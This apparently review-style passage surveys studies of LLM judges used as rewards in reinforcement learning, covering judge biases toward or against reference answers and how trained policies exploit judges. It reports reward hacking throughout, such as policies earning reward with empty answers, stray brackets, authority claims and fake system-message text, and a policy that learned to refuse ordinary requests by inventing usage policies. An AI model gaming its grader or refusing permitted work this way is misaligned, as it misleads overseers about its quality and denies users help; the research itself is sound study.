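In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how judges' choices vary with word overlap, which they calculated as the average of two BLEU and two ROUGE scores. They took 562 news and how-to articles with human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words, and asked language models for summaries of about 100 words to limit the influence of length. Nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters then chose between a human and a machine summary of the same article. A choice counted only if the judge made it again when the order of the summaries was switched.

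Judges rarely chose the human summary at any level of overlap. All but the smallest judge preferred machine summaries most strongly when those summaries shared few words with the human ones. Ordinary machine summaries had overlap scores below 0.55, so the researchers also had models rephrase the human summaries while keeping many of their long phrases. As overlap increased, the judges chose the machine version less often, and their choices depended more on which summary came first. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral judge chose the machine version less than a quarter of the time once overlap exceeded 0.5.

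The experiment provides only indirect evidence about reference-guided judges, because its judges saw the human summary as one of two anonymous candidates and were not told to treat it as a model answer. Part of the apparent preference against resemblance may also arise because judges have little basis for choosing between nearly identical summaries and so choose by the order in which they appear. The experiment suggests that small judges do not favour closeness to human writing on their own, so a preference for closeness to a human reference would have to come from showing them the reference and telling them how to use it.

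It also suggests that it matters whether a human or a language model wrote the reference. A judge's bias towards machine-written text would counteract any bias towards the reference's style if a human wrote the reference. If a language model wrote it, as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, both biases would favour similar answers and be hard to tell apart.

A reference may reduce the influence of a judge's own preferences in factual tasks. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) reported that judges given a reference showed no significant tendency to favour their own answers to open questions, and credited the reference with making them more objective. Those questions had definite answers, so the result may not extend to summaries or essays.

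### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can also rely on the reference too little. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and told judges to grade by the reference they were given. It used about 3,450 questions from four datasets. In a random swap, the false reference was another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* got the reference "Bing Russell", an actor. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer.

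For each question, the judge graded one sentence that gave the true answer and one that gave the false answer. When the reference was false, the judge should have accepted the false answer and rejected the true one. Under random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 27 to 49 points depending on the dataset. On science questions it fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, no better than guessing. Under plausible swaps, its accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points in any condition.

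The overall accuracies hide two different kinds of failure. These are the results for science questions with random swaps, in percent:

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the false reference | Rejected the true answer, which contradicted it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1 | 81.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 47.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

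GPT-4o mostly rejected both answers, as if an answer had to be true and also agree with the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted the true answer 77% of the time, even though the reference contradicted it.

Lee and colleagues traced the failures to the judges' own knowledge. When they replaced a reference with the judge's own answer, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges were able to do the task. The loss was larger when the false reference named a famous person and smaller for facts that change quickly, where a judge is probably less certain. Larger models were not consistently better.

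Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on science questions with random swaps from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points. In all 50 cases the researchers read where reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, GPT-4o had overruled the reference with its own knowledge. Models trained to reason did better. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points on the same questions, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version.

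In these failures, judges relied too little on the reference, but they could still prefer answers that resemble its style. Lee and colleagues used references that conflicted with the judge's factual knowledge, which gave the judge a reason not to follow them. When two answers both agree with the reference and with the judge's knowledge, no such conflict counteracts a preference for the answer closer to the reference.

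The results matter more directly for training data that contains mistakes. If a stored reference is wrong and the policy sometimes gives the same wrong answer, a judge like GPT-4o would often reject both that answer and the correct one, so every rollout would get a reward of 0 and GRPO would have nothing to reinforce. A judge like GPT-5 would grade by the reference and reward the mistake.

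## Training against judges that check for a matching answer

A policy gains little by copying a reference's style when the judge only checks whether the answers match. The reference is often a single number or phrase, the judge is instructed to ignore form, and the verdict is yes or no, so two correct answers normally earn the same reward. Policies have still learned to exploit such judges, mostly with outputs that look nothing like a reference.

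### What the judge compares

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on 2,000 answers to 1,000 questions in general reasoning, logic and mathematics. The references are divided equally among numbers, mathematical expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts. The benchmark excludes proofs and open-ended questions.

They prompt the judge to compare only the final results, ignore errors in the working, and rely on the reference instead of checking the answer itself. They also tell it to ignore how an answer is expressed and "irrelevant details such as units, symbols, whether or not to approximate".

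Good judges mostly follow these instructions. GPT-4o gave the right verdict on 93.2% of the answers and Qwen3-32B on 95.8%. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 78.9%.

The remaining errors show where an answer can still benefit from resembling the reference. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly overall, but only 87.1% of those with several values. Judges often rejected correct lists for being in a different order from the reference, even when order did not matter. They also rejected correct expressions that looked different from the reference because they were not simplified. On short texts, GPT-4o's accuracy was 93.3% when a particular word or phrase was required and 85.3% when it had to compare meanings.

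A policy could therefore get more reward by listing values in the reference's order, which would be mimicry of notation. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct but the judge rejects one because of the order of its values, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.6 and the others get +0.38. Yan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with several judges and found that more accurate judges led to larger gains in mathematics, but they did not report whether the policy adopted the references' notation.

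Notation affects programs that compare text much more than it affects judges. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested 36 models on 15 tasks. For questions about a given passage, a program extracted each final answer and compared it with the reference using ROUGE-L. This understated the accuracy of one 4-billion-parameter model by 30.8 points, even though the model had followed the required format. Wordy answers were a common cause of such errors. On the four passage tasks, the program's verdicts were right 67% to 77% of the time, compared with 81% to 93% for a 12-billion-parameter judge.

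Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in mathematics. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, rule-based checkers almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected 14% of correct ones on average. When a small language model rechecked the rejected answers during training, the policy's average score on six benchmarks reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% using the rules alone. Replacing or supplementing rules with a judge can thus weaken the incentive to copy the reference's notation.

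### Answers with no content

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges given a reference answer can still accept responses with no content. They discovered this when an ordinary training run collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and contained only phrases that normally introduce a solution, but the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept rewarding them.

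In later tests, this judge accepted empty answers 66.8% of the time on average, although its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.88). Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting empty answers. The errors seem to come partly from showing the judge the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, leaving only the reference and the answer, the judge's false acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question solves it and then approves its own solution.

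The prompt may also explain why the same model accepted only 1.2% of the empty or manipulative answers that Huang and colleagues gave it. Their prompt for general-purpose judges leaves out the question and includes an instruction to reject nonsensical answers.

In their training runs, a policy discovered such answers by itself. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, which made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers, and used it to recheck rejected answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy. After about 450 steps, the reward rose well above what GPT-4o would have given the same outputs. The policy had begun to write single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text, and its accuracy later collapsed. The judge without fine-tuning was less accurate, but the policy did not exploit it. The policy also did not exploit a third judge, which gives a verdict without first writing out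 its reasoning. That judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well it will work in training, because the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger may stop it or cause collapse. In one of the studies, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. It reached 75.9% when all rewards were correct.

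Some exploits use long outputs rather than empty ones. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training filled its tool calls with increasingly complex code-like strings, which led the judge to accept them by mistake. Adding a style check stopped this. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers to factual questions. The references for such questions are short, so if a policy exploited this weakness, its answers would become less like them.

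### A judge that scored correctness from 1 to 5

In a small experiment, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) compared a judge with a rule-based reward in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained Qwen2.5 policies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems with numerical answers. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, scored correctness from 1 to 5, given the problem, the true answer and the policy's full response. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

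| Training | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Rule-based reward | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Judge | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, with KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, with gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while test accuracy peaked early. The policy had learned to add stray brackets and made-up HTML tags, which the judge rewarded even though it was given the correct answer. The larger policy ended far below its starting accuracy. Since the rule-based reward worked well with the same policies and problems, the judge must have caused the failure.

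Gradient regularization penalizes large gradients, on the theory that exploits often occur at sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. It preserved more accuracy than the KL penalty. The training already used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so dropping that step does not by itself prevent this kind of exploit.

The brackets and tags are not reference mimicry, because a reference that consists of a number contains neither.

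### Which flaw a policy finds first

A judge may have many flaws that a policy never discovers. Lyu and colleagues proposed that the first one a policy exploits depends on how often the policy already produces the relevant pattern, as well as on how often the judge wrongly accepts it. They call the combination exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of rollouts per training step, p̂ is the share of the policy's outputs that show the pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern as correct. Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

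They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, seven judges and 14 known patterns, including single symbols, random characters, unsupported claims that the answer is correct, and text that imitates a system message. Every problem had an integer answer. A rule-based answer key, hidden from the policy, served as an independent check. Each run lasted 300 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

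Only 19 of the policy's 174,760 sampled responses contained any of these patterns, so exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted them all. The researchers therefore seeded the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some of the answers replaced. About a quarter of the examples contained a pattern. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that every pattern appeared at every level.

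The 36 main runs included 33 with a seeded policy and 3 unseeded controls. A pattern counted as exploited once judge-accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the seeded runs and none of the controls. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest starting frequency in only 2.

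Six more runs used only two seeded patterns each, in smaller amounts. In one, a claim of authority made up 2.1% of the policy's outputs and the judge accepted it 61% of the time, for an exposure of 3.3. A fake explanation made up 0.6% and the judge accepted it 90% of the time, for an exposure of 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, at step 60. In all six runs, the policy first exploited the pattern with the higher exposure.

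Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the number of steps before the first exploit appeared was about 280 divided by that exploit's exposure, and no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. In four other runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected one pattern and predicted which pattern would then dominate. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three of these runs, while those based on the false-positive rate were correct in none.

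All the exploitation occurred on hard prompts, which the original policy answered correctly 16.6% of the time, compared with 76.1% for easy ones. The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of early responses on hard prompts and 61% to 67% on easy ones. GRPO therefore gave an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard prompt, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. The hard and easy prompts also came from different mixtures of sources, which may explain part of the difference.

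These results help explain why a policy in Huang and colleagues' runs exploited the more accurate of two judges. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges, the fine-tuned one accepted a lone bracket on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, so the same policy had much higher exposure with the fine-tuned judge. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one.

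Newer judges can still have such flaws. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model from 2026 accepted a lone bracket on 84.7% of problems but almost none of the other patterns. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model accepted each pattern on at most 1.5% of problems.

The experiment is strong evidence about which of several available exploits comes to dominate, since the researchers varied the patterns' frequency separately from the judge's errors. It does not show how often exploitation arises naturally, because the researchers seeded the patterns, or how larger policies behave, because they might discover patterns outside the 14.

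### Whether exposure could apply to style

No published experiment appears to have applied exposure to reference mimicry, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Reference-like style may be common in a policy's first samples, whereas empty answers are rare. If a judge slightly prefers that style, training might reinforce it early, without seeding.

Lyu and colleagues also used a second score that allows a rough comparison. It takes into account that a pattern gains only if the judge accepts it more often than the average response:

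$$\text{score} = \hat{p} \cdot \frac{\text{FPR} - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Here q is the share of all responses that the judge accepts. For a style, the judge's acceptance rate for answers in that style replaces FPR. Suppose the judge accepts half of all rollouts, 30% of rollouts have a final answer in the reference's style, and the judge accepts those rollouts five percentage points more often than equally good ones in other styles. The style's acceptance rate is then 3.5 percentage points above average, and its score is 0.3 × 0.035/0.5, or 0.021.

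The claim of authority that won in the two-pattern run scores about 0.02. Without seeding, all 14 patterns together would score at most 0.0002, even if the judge accepted every one. With these invented numbers, a mild preference for a common style would affect the first updates as much as a seeded exploit did, and about a hundred times as much as the unseeded exploits could.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarize. Egashira's team made a rule-based checker accept wrong arithmetic answers that contained a chosen trigger. The damage depended on how often the policy initially used the trigger and how much advantage the trigger brought. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A stylistic habit can therefore be an exploit, though this one was unrelated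 to a reference and was rewarded only because the team built the flaw into the checker.

The same experiment also gives a reason for doubt, because the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The advantage was too small. A five-point preference is far weaker than the flaws that policies have exploited, and differences in correctness could easily outweigh it. The preference would also matter less as the style spread, since fewer rollouts in each group would lack it.

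Lyu and colleagues' runs cannot settle the question. Their judges were usually given only the final boxed answer, so the style of the explanation could not affect the reward, and the answers were integers, which can vary very little in style. Their detectors also classified any response with a boxed answer or real mathematical work as an ordinary attempt, so they would have missed a change in how the policy wrote genuine solutions.

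The rewritten-reference test could answer it, using questions whose answers are phrases or lists. Before training, the experimenter would measure how often the starting model uses each style and, for each version of the reference, how often the judge accepts correct answers in each style. The experimenter would use these rates to make a prediction and record it in advance. The training runs would need no seeding.

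Rephrasing the trained policy's answers without changing their content would show how much of its reward depends on wording. Gupta and Joshi report that rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward for a policy trained with a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. With a judge that checks for a matching answer, scoring the rephrased answers against both versions of the reference would show whether the reward fell because the answers resembled the reference less.

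## Training against judges that grade long answers by a reference

When a judge grades a whole answer, there is no single result to compare, so the answer's wording, layout and length can affect the reward. Tests on fixed answers have not established how much credit such judges give for resemblance to the reference when two answers are equally good. Training experiments can test the other two conditions for reference mimicry: that the policy's answers become more like the references, and that their quality, checked independently, does not improve correspondingly.

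In the studies examined, two groups trained policies against a general-purpose LLM judge that graded long answers with a reference in its prompt. Shi and colleagues used a single round of DPO, and Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Longer experiments with judges that saw no reference answer give some idea of what happens over many steps of training against a grading judge.

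### One round of DPO

Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through full assistant training, and a Qwen2.5-7B model that had only had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a public set of instructions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, and both models first went through SFT on these references.

Each SFT model then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged them itself, with the reference in the prompt. It compared all ten possible pairs. The answers with the best and worst average results became the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l for DPO, which minimizes

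$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the SFT model this stage starts from, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how close the policy stays to π₀. The loss depends on which answer won but not on the margin, so a pair of equally correct answers that differ only in style counts as much as a pair in which one answer is wrong. Something similar happens in a GRPO group where every answer is correct.

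The table gives scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. AlpacaEval has more open-ended instructions and adjusts its scores for answer length, while Arena-Hard has more coding and mathematics.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
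| SFT on references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| SFT, then DPO with BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| SFT, then DPO with self-judging, RefEval | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| SFT, then DPO with the ArmoRM reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge a reference raised AlpacaEval scores by about five points for both models. On Arena-Hard, it raised Llama's score by 4.9 points and Qwen's by 2.3, though Qwen's gain is within the benchmark's margin of error. The error margins also don't include variation between training runs. The gains plausibly came from more accurate judging, because references had also raised agreement with human annotators by five points for Llama-3-8B judges and three points for Qwen2.5-7B judges.

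### Better answers or the reference author's style

The gains by type of task are evidence against pure mimicry. When Shi and colleagues compared the two self-judged versions of each model, the reference helped both Llama and Qwen substantially in coding and mathematics. In creative tasks it helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. A judge with a worked solution in its prompt can pick out the sample that reaches the same result, which would explain the gains in coding and mathematics. If the policies had learned only DeepSeek-V3's manner of writing, creative tasks should have benefited at least as much. However, GPT-4 models produced these scores too, and running the code or checking the final results would have been a stronger test.

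ArmoRM, a reward model that uses no reference, led to about the same scores as RefEval, so models can reach these scores without extra reward for resembling the reference during DPO. But every model in this comparison had already learned to write like DeepSeek-V3 during SFT, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much that style helps on the benchmarks.

ROUGE rewards only wording shared with the reference. Choosing answers by ROUGE produced about 60% of RefEval's gain over SFT on Arena-Hard, for both models, but only 10% to 13% of its gain on AlpacaEval. Most of RefEval's gain on AlpacaEval therefore came from something other than shared wording. That could be better content, but it could also be tone or formatting, which ROUGE barely measures.

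Training with ROUGE as the reward also did no visible harm, since all four scores were higher than after SFT alone. This weakens the evidence in RefEval's favour, because if a reward explicitly based on resemblance improves every score, the experiment is unlikely to reveal damage from a judge that favours resemblance much less.

Shi and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval score, then the Arena-Hard score.

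| Training | DeepSeek-V3 references | GPT-4o-mini references |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on references | 53.9 / 42.2 | 28.7 / 40.7 |
| Self-judging, no reference | 67.5 / 53.8 | 42.6 / 41.7 |
| Self-judging, RefEval | 73.1 / 58.7 | 44.4 / 58.3 |

On Arena-Hard, the two RefEval models scored almost the same, so that score did not depend on DeepSeek-V3's style in particular. On AlpacaEval they scored almost 29 points apart, and most of that gap was already present after SFT. Something in DeepSeek-V3's answers that GPT-4o-mini's lacked evidently raised scores from the AlpacaEval judge. The two sets of references differ in quality as well as style, so the comparison cannot show which was responsible.

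The Arena-Hard score rose from 41.7 without a reference to 58.3 with one, which is surprising for such weak references. The judge, GPT-4o, may have favored the style of the references because they came from GPT-4o-mini, a model in the same family. But SFT copies the references' style directly, and SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers scored no higher on Arena-Hard than SFT on DeepSeek-V3's. The gain could also be due to chance, since each condition was run only once.

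A judge's small preference for answers that resemble the reference can grow only a little in one round of DPO. Suppose the judge's ranking has a correlation of 0.1 with resemblance to the reference, and both are roughly normally distributed. On average, the best of five random draws lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the worst lies 1.16 below it. The preferred and rejected answers would then differ in resemblance by an average of 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23 standard deviations, and the preferred answer would resemble the reference more closely in about 57% of pairs.

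That could teach a mild tendency. But the SFT model writes all five answers before DPO begins, so the policy cannot build on that tendency as it could with GRPO.

Shi and colleagues did not report how long the models' answers were or how closely they resembled the references, before or after DPO. Those measurements would help more than any of these inferences.

### GRPO on ratings against a reference

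Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per prompt. Their main proposal was to grade answers with lists of criteria. In one baseline, GPT-4o-mini instead compared each rollout with a reference written by an expert or a stronger model, and its rating from 1 to 10 was the reward.

One experiment used about 3,500 prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing, all from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model trained on ratings against a reference scored 31.7%, compared with 23.9% for ratings without one and 20.4% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on expert answers. A model trained using lists of criteria that a language model had written with access to the reference scored 35.9%.

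The SFT result is some evidence against mimicry. If the policy had mainly learned to write like the experts, it would probably score about as well as a model trained to copy their wording, but it scored 11 points higher. However, SFT can hurt a model in other ways, for example by teaching it to state facts it does not know, so the gap does not measure how much style the policy picked up.

The references in the larger data sets vary enough in length that mimicry of length would be visible. One question asks for an explanation, with examples, of how well boric acid dissolves in ethanol and benzene, and its reference is a single sentence that names the better solvent. Another asks about the dose of bicarbonate for a patient, and its reference gives a formula, a calculation and a justification for starting with a smaller dose. A judge that rewarded similar length would push the policy towards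 one-line answers on some prompts and several paragraphs on others. The main results include no measure of answer length or similarity to the references.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, but used the physicians' criteria instead of a reference. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was a more independent check. The researchers averaged accuracy over ten runs and again report small gains for criteria over reference ratings. Multiple-choice accuracy can reveal a loss of knowledge, but not whether long answers have become imitative.

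### A reward model trained to recognize the same author

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, made similarity the explicit aim. Their reward model, POLAR, learns to tell whether the same language model wrote two answers. Each training example has two answers a₁ and a₂ from one model and an answer b from another, all to the same prompt x, and the loss is

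$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

Minimizing the loss gives a higher score r to the pair written by the same model. In reinforcement learning, POLAR pairs each rollout with a reference answer and gives the policy more reward when the two seem to come from similar models.

In theory, this objective leads to complete imitation. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy for a reward r has probabilities proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), where π₀ is the starting model. Dou and colleagues derive their method from the reward β log(π_T/π₀), where π_T is the model that the policy should become. Substituting this reward gives

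$$\pi_0 \cdot \exp\left(\log \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_0}\right) = \pi_T$$

so the best policy is the target model itself, with its phrasing and its habits as well as its knowledge. POLAR only approximates this reward, since it sees sample answers and not the target's probabilities.

A second training stage probably reduces the role of style. People rank three answers from a single model, and POLAR learns to score the pair of best and second-best answers above the pair of best and worst. Because the same model wrote all three, recognizing the author no longer helps, and the reward model has to respond to whatever made people prefer one answer to another. But the training objective in this stage has no term that removes the sensitivity to authorship learned earlier.

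Training with POLAR raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 64.49% to 70.47%. Rewarding similarity to a reference can therefore accompany broad improvement, at least when the references are good and people have shaped what counts as similar. These averages don't measure style, so the policies may also have adopted the references' style as they improved.

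### Longer training without a reference answer

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies for up to 1,200 GRPO steps against judges that were given no reference. The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained to predict the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. To check the judges, gpt-oss-120b then scored the policies' answers to test prompts.

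When the judges scored answers without reasoning first, most policies eventually got the highest possible score from them, while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. Neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline, though larger judges delayed it.

A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against judges that reasoned before scoring learned to refuse requests, invent a usage policy that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and add a note praising the refusal. Asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, it replied that platform policy did not allow such essays. It used this strategy consistently across 100 outputs that the researchers inspected. Before they read the outputs, these judges had seemed to solve the problem, because gpt-oss-120b's scores rose throughout training, slowly at first and then rapidly after 700 to 1,000 steps.

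An output like that resembles no sensible reference, so a judge with a real essay in its prompt might reject the refusal at once. However, match-checking judges have accepted empty answers even when given the correct reference. The timing also matters for interpreting the DPO results, because an exploit that takes 700 steps of repeated sampling to develop would not appear in one round of training on fixed answers.

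In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using judges that graded answers by a list of criteria for each prompt. The lists came from a collection generated from reference responses, so the references affected the reward indirectly. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which played no part in the reward, graded the answers by the same criteria.

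One of the training judges was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues also used. Its scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. On medical questions, the whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited early in training and 65% at the end. HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. This is a reason to be cautious about the 31.7% for training on reference ratings, since GPT-4o-mini both trained that model and graded it, although its task in training was different.

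With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the training and panel scores stayed close together. Although the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it compared answers using the medical criteria, it preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

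The criteria help explain the change. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on whether the answer was true or left something out. Answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. A policy can learn to cover the points in its references this way while its answers move further from them in length, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not compare the answers with the references. RefEval's instruction against extra content might discourage this padding.

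A judge's prompt can include a comparison answer without encouraging imitation. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) rewarded Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for factual precision, measured with a faster version of VeriScore. In some runs, they added a small reward when an LLM judge found the answer better than one from the starting model, so copying the starting model's answer would not earn the extra reward.

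| Reward | Supported claims (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and beating the earlier answer | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The win rates come from GPT-4o. Rewarding precision and detail without the comparison led to answers padded with true but less relevant statements. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It answered that he was an immigration attorney and then listed facts about immigration law. A factuality check alone therefore doesn't fully measure the quality of long answers, and the same would be true in a study of mimicry.

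### How easily a policy could find a preference for resemblance

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing stylistic preference under GRPO by planting known biases in a judge. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 judge scored each answer by a list of criteria, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had one chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B on two data sets with each of the four features. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the feature while the score without the bonus stalled or fell.

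The policy found some features much sooner than others. For each run, the researchers calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{g / (1 - g)}{h / (1 - h)}$$

Here g is the share of good answers that have the feature, and h is the share of poor answers that have it, so a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. On the instruction-following data, exploitation of the chosen words, which had a ratio of 1.09, began at step 116. Exploitation of self-praise, which had a ratio of 0.53, began at step 478. Wang and colleagues suggest that training spreads a feature early if it tends to occur in answers that deserve a reward anyway.

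If that explanation is right, resemblance to a good reference should be easy to find. For example, if 60% of good answers and 40% of poor ones are organized like the reference, the odds ratio is (0.6/0.4)/(0.4/0.6), or 2.25, well above any value in the six runs. The same association would make early mimicry hard to notice, because resemblance and quality would rise together.

The policy's ability to produce a feature also mattered. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the format spread more slowly once the policy had found it. A policy that had already been through SFT on its references would not have this difficulty with their style.

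The extrapolation rests on only six runs, and other differences between the features could explain the timing. The planted bonus was also large. It equaled the ordinary score of 0.5 that an answer had to exceed for the researchers to count it as successful. Nobody has shown that a real judge rewards resemblance nearly as much.

### When the benchmark shares the judge's taste

LLM-judged benchmarks are a weak check on a policy trained with an LLM judge, because both judges may reward the same things for the same bad reasons. The clearest case is the Llama policy that learned to refuse requests. Liu and colleagues found that it scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 is the judge, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The exploit worked even though the benchmark used different prompts and a different judge from those in training, and compared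 answers instead of scoring them.

Milder biases carry over too. Wang and colleagues found that the model that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for a model trained without the planted bias. But on a strict test of instruction following, it scored 23.7, below the other model's 33.3. Anyone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have preferred the worse model. In the medical runs, however, self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score.

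Using a different judge for the final test helps only if that judge is accurate. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sensibly used separate judges. A frozen copy of the starting model graded rollouts by a list of criteria, and a stronger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, graded the trained policies with a different prompt. But when Mahmoud and colleagues tested a Qwen3-30B-A3B judge on medical answers, it agreed with their panel on only 61.9% of criteria, and nearly all its errors were giving credit that the panel would not have given.

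In the DPO experiments of Shi and colleagues, the training and benchmark judges may both favour the style of DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so the benchmark judges clearly rate its combination of content and presentation highly. A policy might gain points by imitating only the presentation. Nothing suggests that these policies learned anything as extreme as refusing requests, but we can't tell from their scores whether their answers got better or just came to look more like DeepSeek-V3's.

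### Not observed and not measured

The table lists what each group reported about the answers themselves and which checks it used besides the training reward.

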